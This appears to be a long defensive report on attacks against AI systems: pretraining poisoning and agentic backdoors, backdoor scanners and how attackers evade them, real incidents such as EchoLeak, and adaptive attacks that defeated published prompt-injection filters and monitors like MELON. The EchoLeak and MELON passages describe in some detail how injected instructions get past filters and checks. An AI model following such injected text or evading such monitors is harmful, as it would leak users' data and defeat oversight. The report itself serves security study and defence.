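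A document posted online may not reach the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used simulated comments to estimate the chance that a comment on a public web page would. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to remove low-quality text. Multiplying these figures gives a chance of about 0.13% per page, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents.

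Most of those pages have no comments. By the same figures, about 6,300 pages with comments would be enough, which is feasible with software that posts automatically. The estimate relies on one public set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones.

### Whether later training removes the backdoor

Two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about whether post-training removes what an attacker has planted.

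Graf and colleagues planted comments in training data that favoured one of two competing brands. When these comments made up 0.1% of the training tokens, a raw 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the attacker's brand 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After further training on clean conversations, the rates fell to 54.0% for the poisoned model and 51.3% for the clean one. About 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest.

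Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous behaviour, in which an agent downloads and runs the attacker's program. They poisoned 0.1% of a training set of 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. When the trigger was a kind of file path that could occur naturally on the victim's computer, the largest model, with four billion parameters, issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests. When the trigger was a rare string in material the agent read, the rate was 10.5%. Both rates rose with model size.

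The poisoned models of that size averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks and the clean model scored 58.3%, so the scores did not reveal the backdoor.

The studies' results probably differ because the attackers planted different things. Clean conversations may gradually correct a general preference but are unlikely to affect a rule about a particular file path. The form of the poisoned text also mattered. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose produced the 92.7% rate, while imitation conversations that demonstrated it produced only 3.2%. Ordinary prose is also harder for developers to filter out.

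However, Hu and colleagues needed far more than 250 documents, as their 0.1% amounted to about 500,000. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the rare string, the agent issued the command for 1.4% of requests. Harmful actions therefore seem much harder to plant than gibberish, at least in small models. Nobody knows how many documents an attacker would need to plant them in a commercial model, which may be hundreds of times larger.

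### The supply chain of an adapted model

The benefits office described earlier might download a base model, train it further on past cases, connect it to a database of regulations and add plug-ins for email and case files. Each step gives different people a chance to tamper with the system.

The developer's staff and contractors, and anyone who can publish text on the web, may be able to influence the base model. Usually only the developer can inspect the training data. An attacker can also upload an altered copy of the model to a public repository, possibly with ordinary malware in its files. Business Today's *AI's Weakest Link*, an opinion article, cites about 100 models on the repository Hugging Face that ran an attacker's code on any machine that loaded them. The office can scan for malware, but Microsoft (2026) explains that a poisoned model's hidden behaviour is in its weights, where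 there is no malicious code to find.

The data used to adapt the model may come from contractors who write examples, or from claimants whose letters end up among the past cases. The office holds this data, so it can check it. It should check carefully, because the experiments on chat models suggest that adding good examples does little to reduce the effect of bad ones. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and model files can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

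Adaptation can also activate a backdoor that is already in the base model. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which further training is the trigger. Such a model could pass every test when the office downloads it and then misbehave after training on clean data. The office therefore needs to test the adapted model as well.

An attacker can poison a retrieval database without affecting the model's training. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an attack, PoisonedRAG, that succeeded over 90% of the time with five planted documents per target question. Anyone who can submit or edit documents could try this. But the office can record who added each document and delete a bad one, which is much easier than removing a backdoor from a model's weights.

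A plug-in's security depends on its publisher and on the software libraries it uses. Business Today describes a representative AI product that includes about 12,000 software packages, far more than an office could review. In early 2026, attackers released a backdoored version of one such library, LiteLLM, that stole passwords and keys for cloud services.

### Signatures and provenance records

A digital signature shows who released a file and that nobody has altered it since. It would expose a swapped copy of a model, but it does not show that the original is harmless. *AI Security Incident Case*, by the security company NSFOCUS, describes a June 2026 attack on 32 packages published under a Red Hat name. The attackers had hijacked the publishing credentials, so the malicious packages carried valid signatures.

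An auditor can sometimes verify ordinary software by rebuilding it from its source code and checking that the result is identical. Business Today points out that this fails for models, because two runs of the same training procedure produce different weights. Anyone relying on a model's provenance record therefore has to trust the organisation that wrote it.

### Searching for the trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes Microsoft's scanner, which relies on language models' tendency to memorise training data. When the scanner gives a poisoned model only the markers that normally begin a conversation, the model often reproduces fragments of the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then tries parts of these fragments as triggers and ranks them by their effects, such as a sharp drop in the randomness of the output. It does not need to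 find the exact trigger, because part of one often works too.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, for backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the result is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 21%. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. Microsoft itself recommends the scanner as only one part of a defence.

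Triggers that are not fixed strings are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor that responds to a topic. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers that describe a situation, such as the year being 2028. Even though they knew the planted behaviour, they succeeded only with simple artificial backdoors and failed in more realistic settings.

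A search for a backdoor's trigger can also turn up other strings that jailbreak the model. In *ToxScreen* (2026), three gradient-based methods never recovered the planted trigger and found such strings instead. These strings also exist for clean models, so finding one is not evidence of a backdoor.

An attacker who knows how a search for backdoors works may be able to avoid it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a method that recovers part of a backdoor's trigger from the model's weights, without running the model. It worked on all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but on none of the 16 that the attacker had kept out of the layers the method examines.

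A backdoor may be easier to detect when it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple detectors that read a model's internal activations. In deliberately backdoored models, these detectors scored a triggered input higher than a normal one more than 99% of the time. The results come from controlled experiments. An office would need access to the model's internals to run such a detector on every request.

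### What a buyer can establish

An office that rents a model through an online service has only black-box access, meaning it can see the model's replies but not its internals. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests an inexpensive check for such cases, in which software feeds each reply back to the model as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. With 20 ordinary starting prompts, the check found backdoors in five of six models, and 92% of its alarms were correct. With a single starting prompt, it detected a backdoor only 19.2% of the time.

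The researchers gave each model backdoors from eleven categories, so a model with only one would probably be harder to catch. The check also requires a way to recognise malicious output, which is fairly easy for malware but not for a slight bias against some benefit claims.

An office that has the weights can also run a trigger search, but a clean result rules out only the kinds of backdoor the search can find. Tests on the office's own letters, file names and case records are more useful than a standard benchmark because they might contain a trigger that occurs naturally in its work, like the file paths that Hu and colleagues used. They would still miss a trigger that is a random string or a future date. If 10,000 such tests reveal no misbehaviour, the failure rate on similar cases is probably below 0.03%, but it could still be close to 100% when the trigger is present. To learn more, the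 office has to rely on the developer to search the training data, and it may want to make that search a condition of the purchase.

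## How often are high-stakes systems attacked outside the laboratory?

Researchers carried out almost all the attacks described so far, mostly against models in their own test setups. A public body also needs to know how often real attackers do such things and what damage results. The evidence falls into three grades:

- a digital demonstration, in which researchers fool a model by giving it altered files or text
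- a field test, in which researchers fool a model through a real camera, or fool a complete product such as a car or an office assistant
- real harm, in which someone with a motive attacks a system in use and causes a loss.

A real attacker's failed attempt is evidence of motive but not of harm.

### Altered road signs

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt and colleagues produced the field's most famous picture, a stop sign with a few black and white stickers on it. They computed the stickers with white-box access to a classifier they had trained themselves. A change that works on one photograph usually fails when the camera moves, so they searched for a single pattern that worked across many photographs taken in different conditions. The classifier misread the sign as the researchers intended in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video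 frames from a moving vehicle. The experiment tested the stickers in the field but did not test the vision system of any car on the market.

A classifier receives a picture that mainly shows the sign, but a car needs a detector that can find signs within a whole street scene. A reply published three months later stated its finding in its title, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) agreed that these signs did not endanger detectors at the time, but added that other attacks could fool detectors. In the same year, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs had consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving conditions, in an attack that used only black-box access to the system.

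In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the US. They reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from a detector. They designed the stickers to fool two publicly available types of detector, then drove each car past the altered signs. Of 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign, 28 never worked. The other two, both against the same car's recognition of stop signs, worked on all three attempts. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers tested whether attacks designed for one detection model worked on another.

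The researchers suggest that one reason is memory. After detecting a sign for one second, three of the four cars kept it in memory even when it had been out of sight for a minute, and cleared it only after driving past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. If there are ten such moments and the stickers work 90% of the time at each, independently, the chance of hiding the sign is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Memory helps an attacker who uses a fake sign, because the car has to detect it only once. Even if the fake sign works just 10% of the time at each of the ten moments, its chance of success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

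The arithmetic is sound, but memory cannot fully explain the test results. The only car that the stickers fooled remembered signs, and the one car that did not remember them resisted every attack.

The test was also limited to driving at 5 mph on a rooftop car park in sunshine. The researchers recorded whether the dashboard displayed the sign, not whether the car would have stopped. They tested only attacks that hide signs, although their analysis suggests that fake signs are more dangerous. The test is still the best evidence on cars that people buy, and it suggests that stickers designed to fool one detector seldom work on a car that uses another.

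There seems to be no publicly documented crash that an attacker caused by putting a computed adversarial pattern on a road sign. Anyone who wants to cause a crash can remove or cover the sign, which takes no computation and also works on human drivers.

### Medical images

In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, published in *Science* in 2019, Finlayson and colleagues asked who would gain from fooling a diagnostic model. They mainly suspected people who already handle the images and have money at stake, rather than saboteurs. For example, if an insurer pays for an operation only when its own software confirms the diagnosis from a scan, a clinic that wants the fee could alter the scan slightly so that the software confirms it. Finlayson and colleagues considered this plausible because some providers already choose billing codes that pay more than the treatment justifies.

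The technical evidence consisted of digital demonstrations. Members of the same team had earlier built classifiers for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and skin cancer. With white-box access, they reduced the accuracy of all three to zero by changing the images in ways a doctor would not notice. Medical classifiers therefore fail in the same way as the classifiers of small photographs described earlier.

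Mirsky and colleagues came closer to real hospital conditions in *CT-GAN* (2019). They wrote software that adds lung tumours to CT scans or removes them, and in a field test conducted with a hospital's permission, they showed that a small device hidden on its network could intercept and alter scans. Three radiologists who did not know about the tampering diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with added tumours and found none in 94% of those with tumours removed. The changes also fooled a screening model. The attack requires access to the hospital's network, but an attacker with that access doesn't need to exploit the peculiarities of a classifier, because a realistic fake deceives the doctor as well. The remedies are encryption and digital signatures for scans, which a hospital should probably have whether or not it uses AI.

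More recent work uses prompt injection. Clusmann and colleagues showed in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025) that text hidden in a medical image, some of it too faint for people to notice, could make general-purpose commercial models overlook a visible lesion. These were digital demonstrations, and none of the models was part of a hospital's diagnostic system, but the attacks didn't require white-box access or computing gradients.

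There appears to be no public case of an altered medical image causing real harm. A dishonest clinic has easier ways to cheat, such as submitting another patient's scan. Finlayson and colleagues' argument depends on insurers letting software decide claims without a doctor's review, so the risk will grow if that practice becomes common.

### Faces and identity checks

Face recognition is different because criminals have already defeated it for money. Research on attacking it began with *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), in which Sharif and colleagues used white-box access to a recognition model to compute a coloured pattern for printed spectacle frames. The model identified a man wearing one pair as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of images. Real people wore the glasses in front of a real camera, but the model was the researchers' own and could distinguish at most 143 people.

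MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes two people in China who began deceiving a government tax system in 2018. They bought photographs of other people's faces, turned them into moving videos, and fed the videos to the system through phones they had modified to bypass the camera. They then issued fake invoices worth about $77 million.

The catalogue also includes a case much like the benefits office example described earlier. Between October 2020 and December 2021, a man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California. The state relied on software from ID.me that compared a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. The man obtained forged driving licences that combined stolen personal details with pictures of himself in various wigs, then wore the matching wig for each selfie. He received at least $3.4 million.

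Both frauds harmed public bodies. In California, the face comparison may have worked correctly, since the selfie and the licence showed the same man. The failure was in accepting the licence as genuine, so a face recognition model with perfect certified robustness would have approved the same claims. In China, the system failed because it could not tell a live person from a video. An agency that tested its supplier's model only against small changes to pixels would not have found either weakness.

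### EchoLeak, Amazon Q and GeminiJack

Of the three 2025 incidents often cited as proof that prompt injection is now a practical threat, two were field tests by security researchers and the third was a failed attempt by a real attacker.

EchoLeak, publicly listed as software vulnerability CVE-2025-32711, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a worker's email and files. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain how the attack got past several safeguards in turn. The attacker only had to email someone in the target organisation. The email read like an ordinary request to a human colleague, so Microsoft's injection filter did not block it. When the worker later asked Copilot about something related, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the instructions in the email.

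The instructions made Copilot put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. Microsoft's filter for removing outside links missed one way of writing them. The worker's software automatically tried to load the image, which would send the details to whoever ran that address. Another rule allowed images only from approved sites, so the researchers routed the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list. The worker did not have to click anything and would have seen at most a broken image.

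Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before it became public in June, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of an injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system, but write that private disclosure prevented harm. Under the grades used here, EchoLeak is a strong field test, because the researchers defeated the real safeguards of a widely used product with no access beyond the ability to send an email.

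GeminiJack was a similar vulnerability in Google's Gemini Enterprise. In June 2025, researchers at Noma Security found that they could plant instructions in a shared document, calendar entry or email that the assistant might retrieve during an employee's search. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* describes how the assistant would then search the company's data for sensitive terms and leak the results through the address of an image, as in EchoLeak. Google separated two products that had shared the vulnerable design, and the researchers published their demonstration in December, after the fix.

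The attack on Amazon Q, a programming assistant, was a crime. In July 2025, someone got malicious code into an official release of its extension for VS Code, a code editor. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025), the code contained a prompt telling the assistant to wipe data. Programmers had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since its launch, though not every installation would have had the affected version.

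The attacker got in through an ordinary security mistake. *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, explains that an access token in Amazon's build process had overly broad permissions, which let the attacker add code to the project. The code reached users but did not run because of a syntax error, and AWS found no changes to customers' systems. The syntax error, rather than any resistance to injection in the model, kept this real attack from doing real harm, and nobody knows how many of the assistants would have followed the injected instructions if the code had run.

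*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four teams of researchers broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. These attacks, like the manipulation of a vending machine by OpenAI's GPT-Red, add to the evidence that products are vulnerable, but they do not show how often criminals exploit those vulnerabilities.

TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the security company Forever Security says it found a file disguised as engineering notes on a customer's computer. The file contained instructions for a coding agent to install malware and steal login tokens. The company said it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage, and reproduced it with two leading coding agents. It could not determine how the file got there, and no independent source has confirmed the account.

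### Injections on public web pages

Companies rarely disclose attacks on their own systems, so researchers have looked for planted instructions on the open web. In a study published in April 2026, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion pages a month, for phrases typical of prompt injections. A Gemini model then judged the intent of each match, and people reviewed the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as security articles that quoted an injection to explain it.

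Many of the genuine injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, or attempts to keep AI systems away from a site. A small number were meant to steal data or delete a user's files, and most of these were crude. The researchers did not find significant use of the advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025.

Between November 2025 and February 2026, however, the number of malicious injections rose by 32%. Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the rise could have been from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The figure also counts attempts on web pages, whether or not they succeeded. The trend deserves attention, but an office cannot use it to estimate its own risk of becoming a victim.

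In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections and checked the matches by hand. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Site operators had placed 80.6% of these themselves, and visitors had added 1.8%, for instance in comments.

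With further examples from two search services for internet-connected machines, the total came to 15,387 injections. Their purposes were as follows, with some counted more than once:

| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting an AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Replacing the system's task, purpose unclear | 2,632 |
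| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Fewer than one in a thousand of the injections sought to steal data. Much of the rest came from site owners defending against AI systems that copy their content. But some less common injections matter to public bodies. These include 48 that promoted job candidates to screening software and 157 that tried to make a system run harmful commands.

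Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections worked, in 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages. Models followed the injected instructions in up to 8% of trials when they received a page as plain text, and smaller models were the most susceptible. When the page included its formatting code, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%, probably because the code helps a model recognise that the instruction is part of the page. An office might therefore reduce its risk by changing how its software extracts text.

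Both studies found injections by searching for known phrases, which biases them towards crude attacks. The EchoLeak email avoided such phrases to get past a filter, and these searches would probably have missed it too. The studies also covered only public web pages, and Google notes that its archive excludes most social media. An attacker targeting one benefits office would send a letter or an email, which no public archive contains.

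Security companies see some of what the archives miss, because they monitor their customers' traffic. In December 2025, Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, found a page selling fake military glasses that contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve it as an advertisement. The scam was real, but the group knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a deployed ad reviewer. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to steer agents into cryptocurrency payments. These companies sell protection against the attacks they report, so their findings are better evidence that attempts exist than of how serious the problem is.

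### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Some researchers think their field has studied the wrong attacks. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given little priority to defences against adversarial examples.

Apruzzese and colleagues draw part of their evidence from a commercial detector of phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages, which then went to human experts. In slides for a 2023 talk, the researchers report that the vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. They examined a small group of the rest and found tricks known for decades. They had also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, and found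 no incident that stemmed from an adversarial example.

In a 2021 contest, participants had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. This suggests that computing a change offers attackers little advantage if an expert can guess one that works in so few queries.

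Later papers extend the argument to other systems. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders can neither read the parameters of a model that detects network intruders nor query it freely, and that making changes blindly is the more practical attack. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested attacks on commercial image services and found them less effective than published success rates of over 95% suggest. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases that MITRE ATLAS and others present as real-world attacks. In some of them, academics had attacked a working system without malice, and it was unclear why anyone else would attack it.

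The 9,000 pages in the phishing study were ones about which the detector was unsure, so the sample leaves out any that made it confident in a wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues found with CIFAR-10 images that a successful attack can have this effect on a classifier. Such a page would have passed as legitimate and never reached the experts. The sample is therefore better evidence of what attackers do when they nearly succeed than of what they do when they succeed completely. When Apruzzese and colleagues consider whether real attackers compute gradients, they answer that they "cannot prove it (yet)".

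For classifiers, the sceptics still seem mostly right. The wigs, the videos of faces and the easily removed road signs all fit their account. A rational attacker weighs the expected gain from a method against the money and effort it takes, and compares it with other ways to reach the same goal. An attacker who can succeed with a wig has no need to compute an adversarial pattern for a pair of glasses.

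The same reasoning leads to a different conclusion for language models, because injection is the kind of easy tactic that the sceptics expect attackers to choose. An injection can be a sentence that anyone could write. Google expects more attempts because agents have become more valuable targets and automation is making attacks cheaper. The small attacker model that Yin and colleagues trained supports the point about automation, since it needed only ordinary paid access to its targets. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August 2026 that criminals were developing their own injection tools. The low sophistication of past attempts is therefore weak evidence about the next few years, especially for agents that can move money or read confidential files.

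### What the public record leaves out

The public evidence for each field looks like this:

| Field | Digital demonstrations | Field tests | Real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs | Many | Reliable on some cars, but most attacks fail on most cars | No documented crash |
| Medical images | Many | Altered scans on a hospital's network, with permission | No documented case |
| Faces and identity checks | Many | Printed glasses fooled a research model | Tax and benefits fraud worth millions of dollars, by simple means |
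| Language-model agents | Many | Confidential data taken from Microsoft and Google products | Real attempts, but no confirmed loss in the cases above |

The last column partly reflects how visible each kind of harm is. False benefit claims leave payments that an auditor can trace, and prosecutions make them public. The victim of an attack like EchoLeak would have seen a broken image. A diagnosis based on an altered scan would look correct to the clinic, and a manipulated job application would look like a good one to the employer. If victims noticed one in ten successful attacks and made one in ten of those public, there would be a hundred successful attacks for every publicly known case.

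Public databases can also overcount attacks. The OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, describes the flaw as having "directly led to harm", whereas SC Media describes a proof of concept that the researchers showed in a video. A count based on such entries would mix researchers' findings with crimes.

Calculating an attack rate requires an accurate count of incidents, the number of systems in use and the number of letters, scans or web pages they process. Companies rarely publish the last two figures. Without an attack rate, a public body cannot judge whether a robust model is worth its lower accuracy, which in the section on classifiers was true only if more than about 7% of inputs were attacks. It also cannot tell whether an agent that has run for a year without an incident resisted attacks, failed to notice them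 or was never attacked.

An office can partly answer this question itself. It could search a sample of the letters it has already received for hidden text, and have people recheck a random sample of the agent's decisions against the original documents. These checks would miss well-disguised attacks, but they would at least show whether anyone is trying.

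## Why do defences that pass their own tests fail against attackers who adapt?

Suppose the benefits office finds hidden instructions in some of its letters and buys a filter to block them. In the supplier's tests, the filter blocked 99% of 10,000 known prompt injections. That figure may be accurate, but it only covers texts that people wrote before the filter existed, mostly to fool other systems. Someone who wants to get past this filter will write a new text, then test and revise it until it works.

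Let D be the defence and s(a, D) the probability that attack a succeeds against it. There are then two ways to test D:

- a fixed test measures the average of s(a, D) over a list of attacks that someone compiled without knowing D
- an adaptive test measures the highest s(a, D) that an attacker can reach, with a given budget, after studying D.

A fixed test uses a set list of attacks, so the developer can choose a defence that does well on that list, often unintentionally, for instance by training a filter on similar texts. In an adaptive test, the attacker chooses an attack after the defence is in place, as happens in real use, so only this kind of test measures security against a determined attacker. A fixed test still shows whether a defence stops people who copy old attacks, which has some value because most of the prompt injections that researchers have found on public web pages are crude.

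In an adaptive test, the tester assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works. This assumption comes from cryptography, where Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, which users can easily replace. Most defences for machine learning models have nothing like a key, so a tester should treat everything about them as known.

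### Broken defences for image classifiers

Researchers studying adversarial images learned over several years that defences that pass their own tests can fail against attackers who adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes how other researchers regularly broke defences from leading conferences with variants of simple, known attacks. In 2017, for example, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

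Many image defences seemed to work because they removed the gradient that the test attacks relied on. Suppose software rounds each brightness value in an image to one of ten levels before a classifier processes it. Rounding usually erases a tiny change to the image, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. The attack fails, and the defence passes the test. But a slightly larger change still moves some values to a different level and can fool the classifier. An attacker can find such a change by computing the gradient as if the rounding step were absent.

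In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on unusable gradients of this kind. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they studied, even though the developers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks. Developers who hope their defence works may stop attacking it too early.

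Adversarial training held up under this scrutiny when it generated new attacks against the model at every step, as Mądry and colleagues had done. Certified robustness does not depend on such tests, at least for small changes to the input.

### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies and universities, argue that tests of language models are worse than tests of image classifiers were a decade ago. Developers commonly reuse a fixed set of old jailbreaks or injections, or run a published attack algorithm without adjusting it to the defence.

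One reason is that attacks on text are hard to automate, because a small change in wording may have large, unpredictable effects. GCG, a well-known gradient method, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to compute a string of only 20 tokens.

Nasr and colleagues therefore attacked 12 published defences in four ways, choosing for each defence the methods they thought most likely to succeed:

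- Gradient attacks use white-box access to compute which tokens to replace.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model on its own successes. The model gets five attempts per session, sees the defended system's response and a score after each, and runs 32 sessions per case.
- Search keeps a collection of promising texts. A language model rewrites some of them, another model scores the results, and the software keeps the best for the next round.
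- In a public competition with $20,000 in prizes, more than 500 people attacked defended agents by hand and watched the agents' reasoning and tool calls.

The automated attacks had these results:

| Defence | Approach | Attack method | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Wording of the prompt | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Wording of the prompt | Search | Above 95% |
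| RPO | Wording of the prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Training on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on attacks | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate filter | Search | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Separate filter | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed in every case |
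| MELON | Hidden check | Search | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge |

Spotlighting is a defence that uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest and tells the model to concentrate on the trusted part. Fixed attacks from AgentDojo, the older set of injection cases, succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. People in the competition found 265 attacks that worked against it.

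Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after that text, probably fail because both assume that an injection works by distracting the model from its task. One successful attack on Prompt Sandwiching instead presented the malicious action as a step that the agent had to complete before it could do the task. Reminding the model of the task does nothing against this, and may even help the attacker. Nasr and colleagues found that the same types of attack worked on models with and without prompt-based defences.

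Filters failed for a similar reason. They flag text that seems malicious, but many successful injections read like routine office rules, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many harmless documents. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one part of a defence, because they are easy to install and they stop unsophisticated attackers.

MELON is a defence whose method is meant to stay secret from the attacker. It runs the agent twice, once with the user's real request and once with a request to summarise the material that the agent has read. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the material probably caused it, and MELON raises an alarm. A search given no information about MELON found texts that happened to work only in the first run, and succeeded 76% of the time. When the researchers gave the search a full description of MELON, it soon produced injections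 that told the model to ignore them if it was writing a summary, and the success rate rose to 95%. Secrecy therefore gave some protection, but most attacks succeeded even without knowledge of the method.

The human participants together still did better than the automated search, succeeding in 100% of a selection of scenarios while the search succeeded in 69%. This compares one program with hundreds of people, so it does not show that a typical person would do better than the program.

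These results depend on generous assumptions about the attacker. Nasr and colleagues did not limit the attacker's computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They consider a defence insecure even if breaking it takes a day on a cluster of graphics processors. The search attacks on filters also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which someone posting a letter to a benefits office would not see.

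A buyer also cannot use the table to rank the defences. The researchers followed each developer's own test procedure where they could, so the tasks, target models and definitions of success differ. For example, PIGuard's 71% may be due to a better filter or a harder set of tasks.

The experiments establish that the developers' near-zero figures were little guide to what determined attackers could do. How much such an attacker would have to spend is still largely unknown, but the small attacker model that Yin and colleagues trained through ordinary paid access suggests that the cost can be modest, at least against some commercial models.

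### Web agents and pop-ups

An agent that browses the web often works from screenshots, so an attacker can put an instruction in a pop-up or advertisement, a method researchers call visual prompt injection. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer defences against it. The benchmark combined ten websites, six pop-ups and three goals into 180 attack pages for each type of agent. The goals were to make the agent request a file, type into a fake sign-in page or grant a permission. The pop-ups looked like ordinary notices, and the screenshot did not show the address behind the button.

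The researchers first tested the pages as written, then used a language model to adapt each page to each defence. This attacker received a description of the defence, but not its weights, and feedback on how the defence or the agent responded. It could reword the pop-up or change the background up to ten times.

These are the success rates against agents that had only screenshots to work from. The first column comes from an older set of pop-ups that openly stated a malicious task, and covers only file downloads:

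| Defence | Older pop-ups | New pages, not adapted | New pages, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 92.0% | – |
| WARD-2B, a detector | 0.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard, a detector | 17.3% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction, which compares each action with the user's task | 32.7% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| ICD, which adds examples of safe behaviour to the prompt | 0.0% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

Across all ten defences for this type of agent, adapted attacks succeeded 91.87% of the time on average. This average overstates the effect of adaptation, because seven of the ten defences had already failed on the unadapted pages, with attack success rates of at least 91.5%. WARD-2B went from perfect protection to almost none because the new pop-ups did not state their purpose. Some adapted attacks succeeded more often against a defended agent than the unadapted pages did against an undefended one, presumably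 because the rewording also made the pop-ups more convincing to the agent.

SnapGuard, DeAction and ICD are more informative, since they did reduce the success of the unadapted pages. SnapGuard did so largely by accident, because nearly all its alarms came from a check on a page's visual complexity and the fake sign-in pages were very plain. The attacker could put a screenshot of a real website behind the sign-in form, which probably explains much of the rise to 78.3%. In a fixed test, SnapGuard would have appeared to recognise attacks, although it was mostly detecting empty backgrounds.

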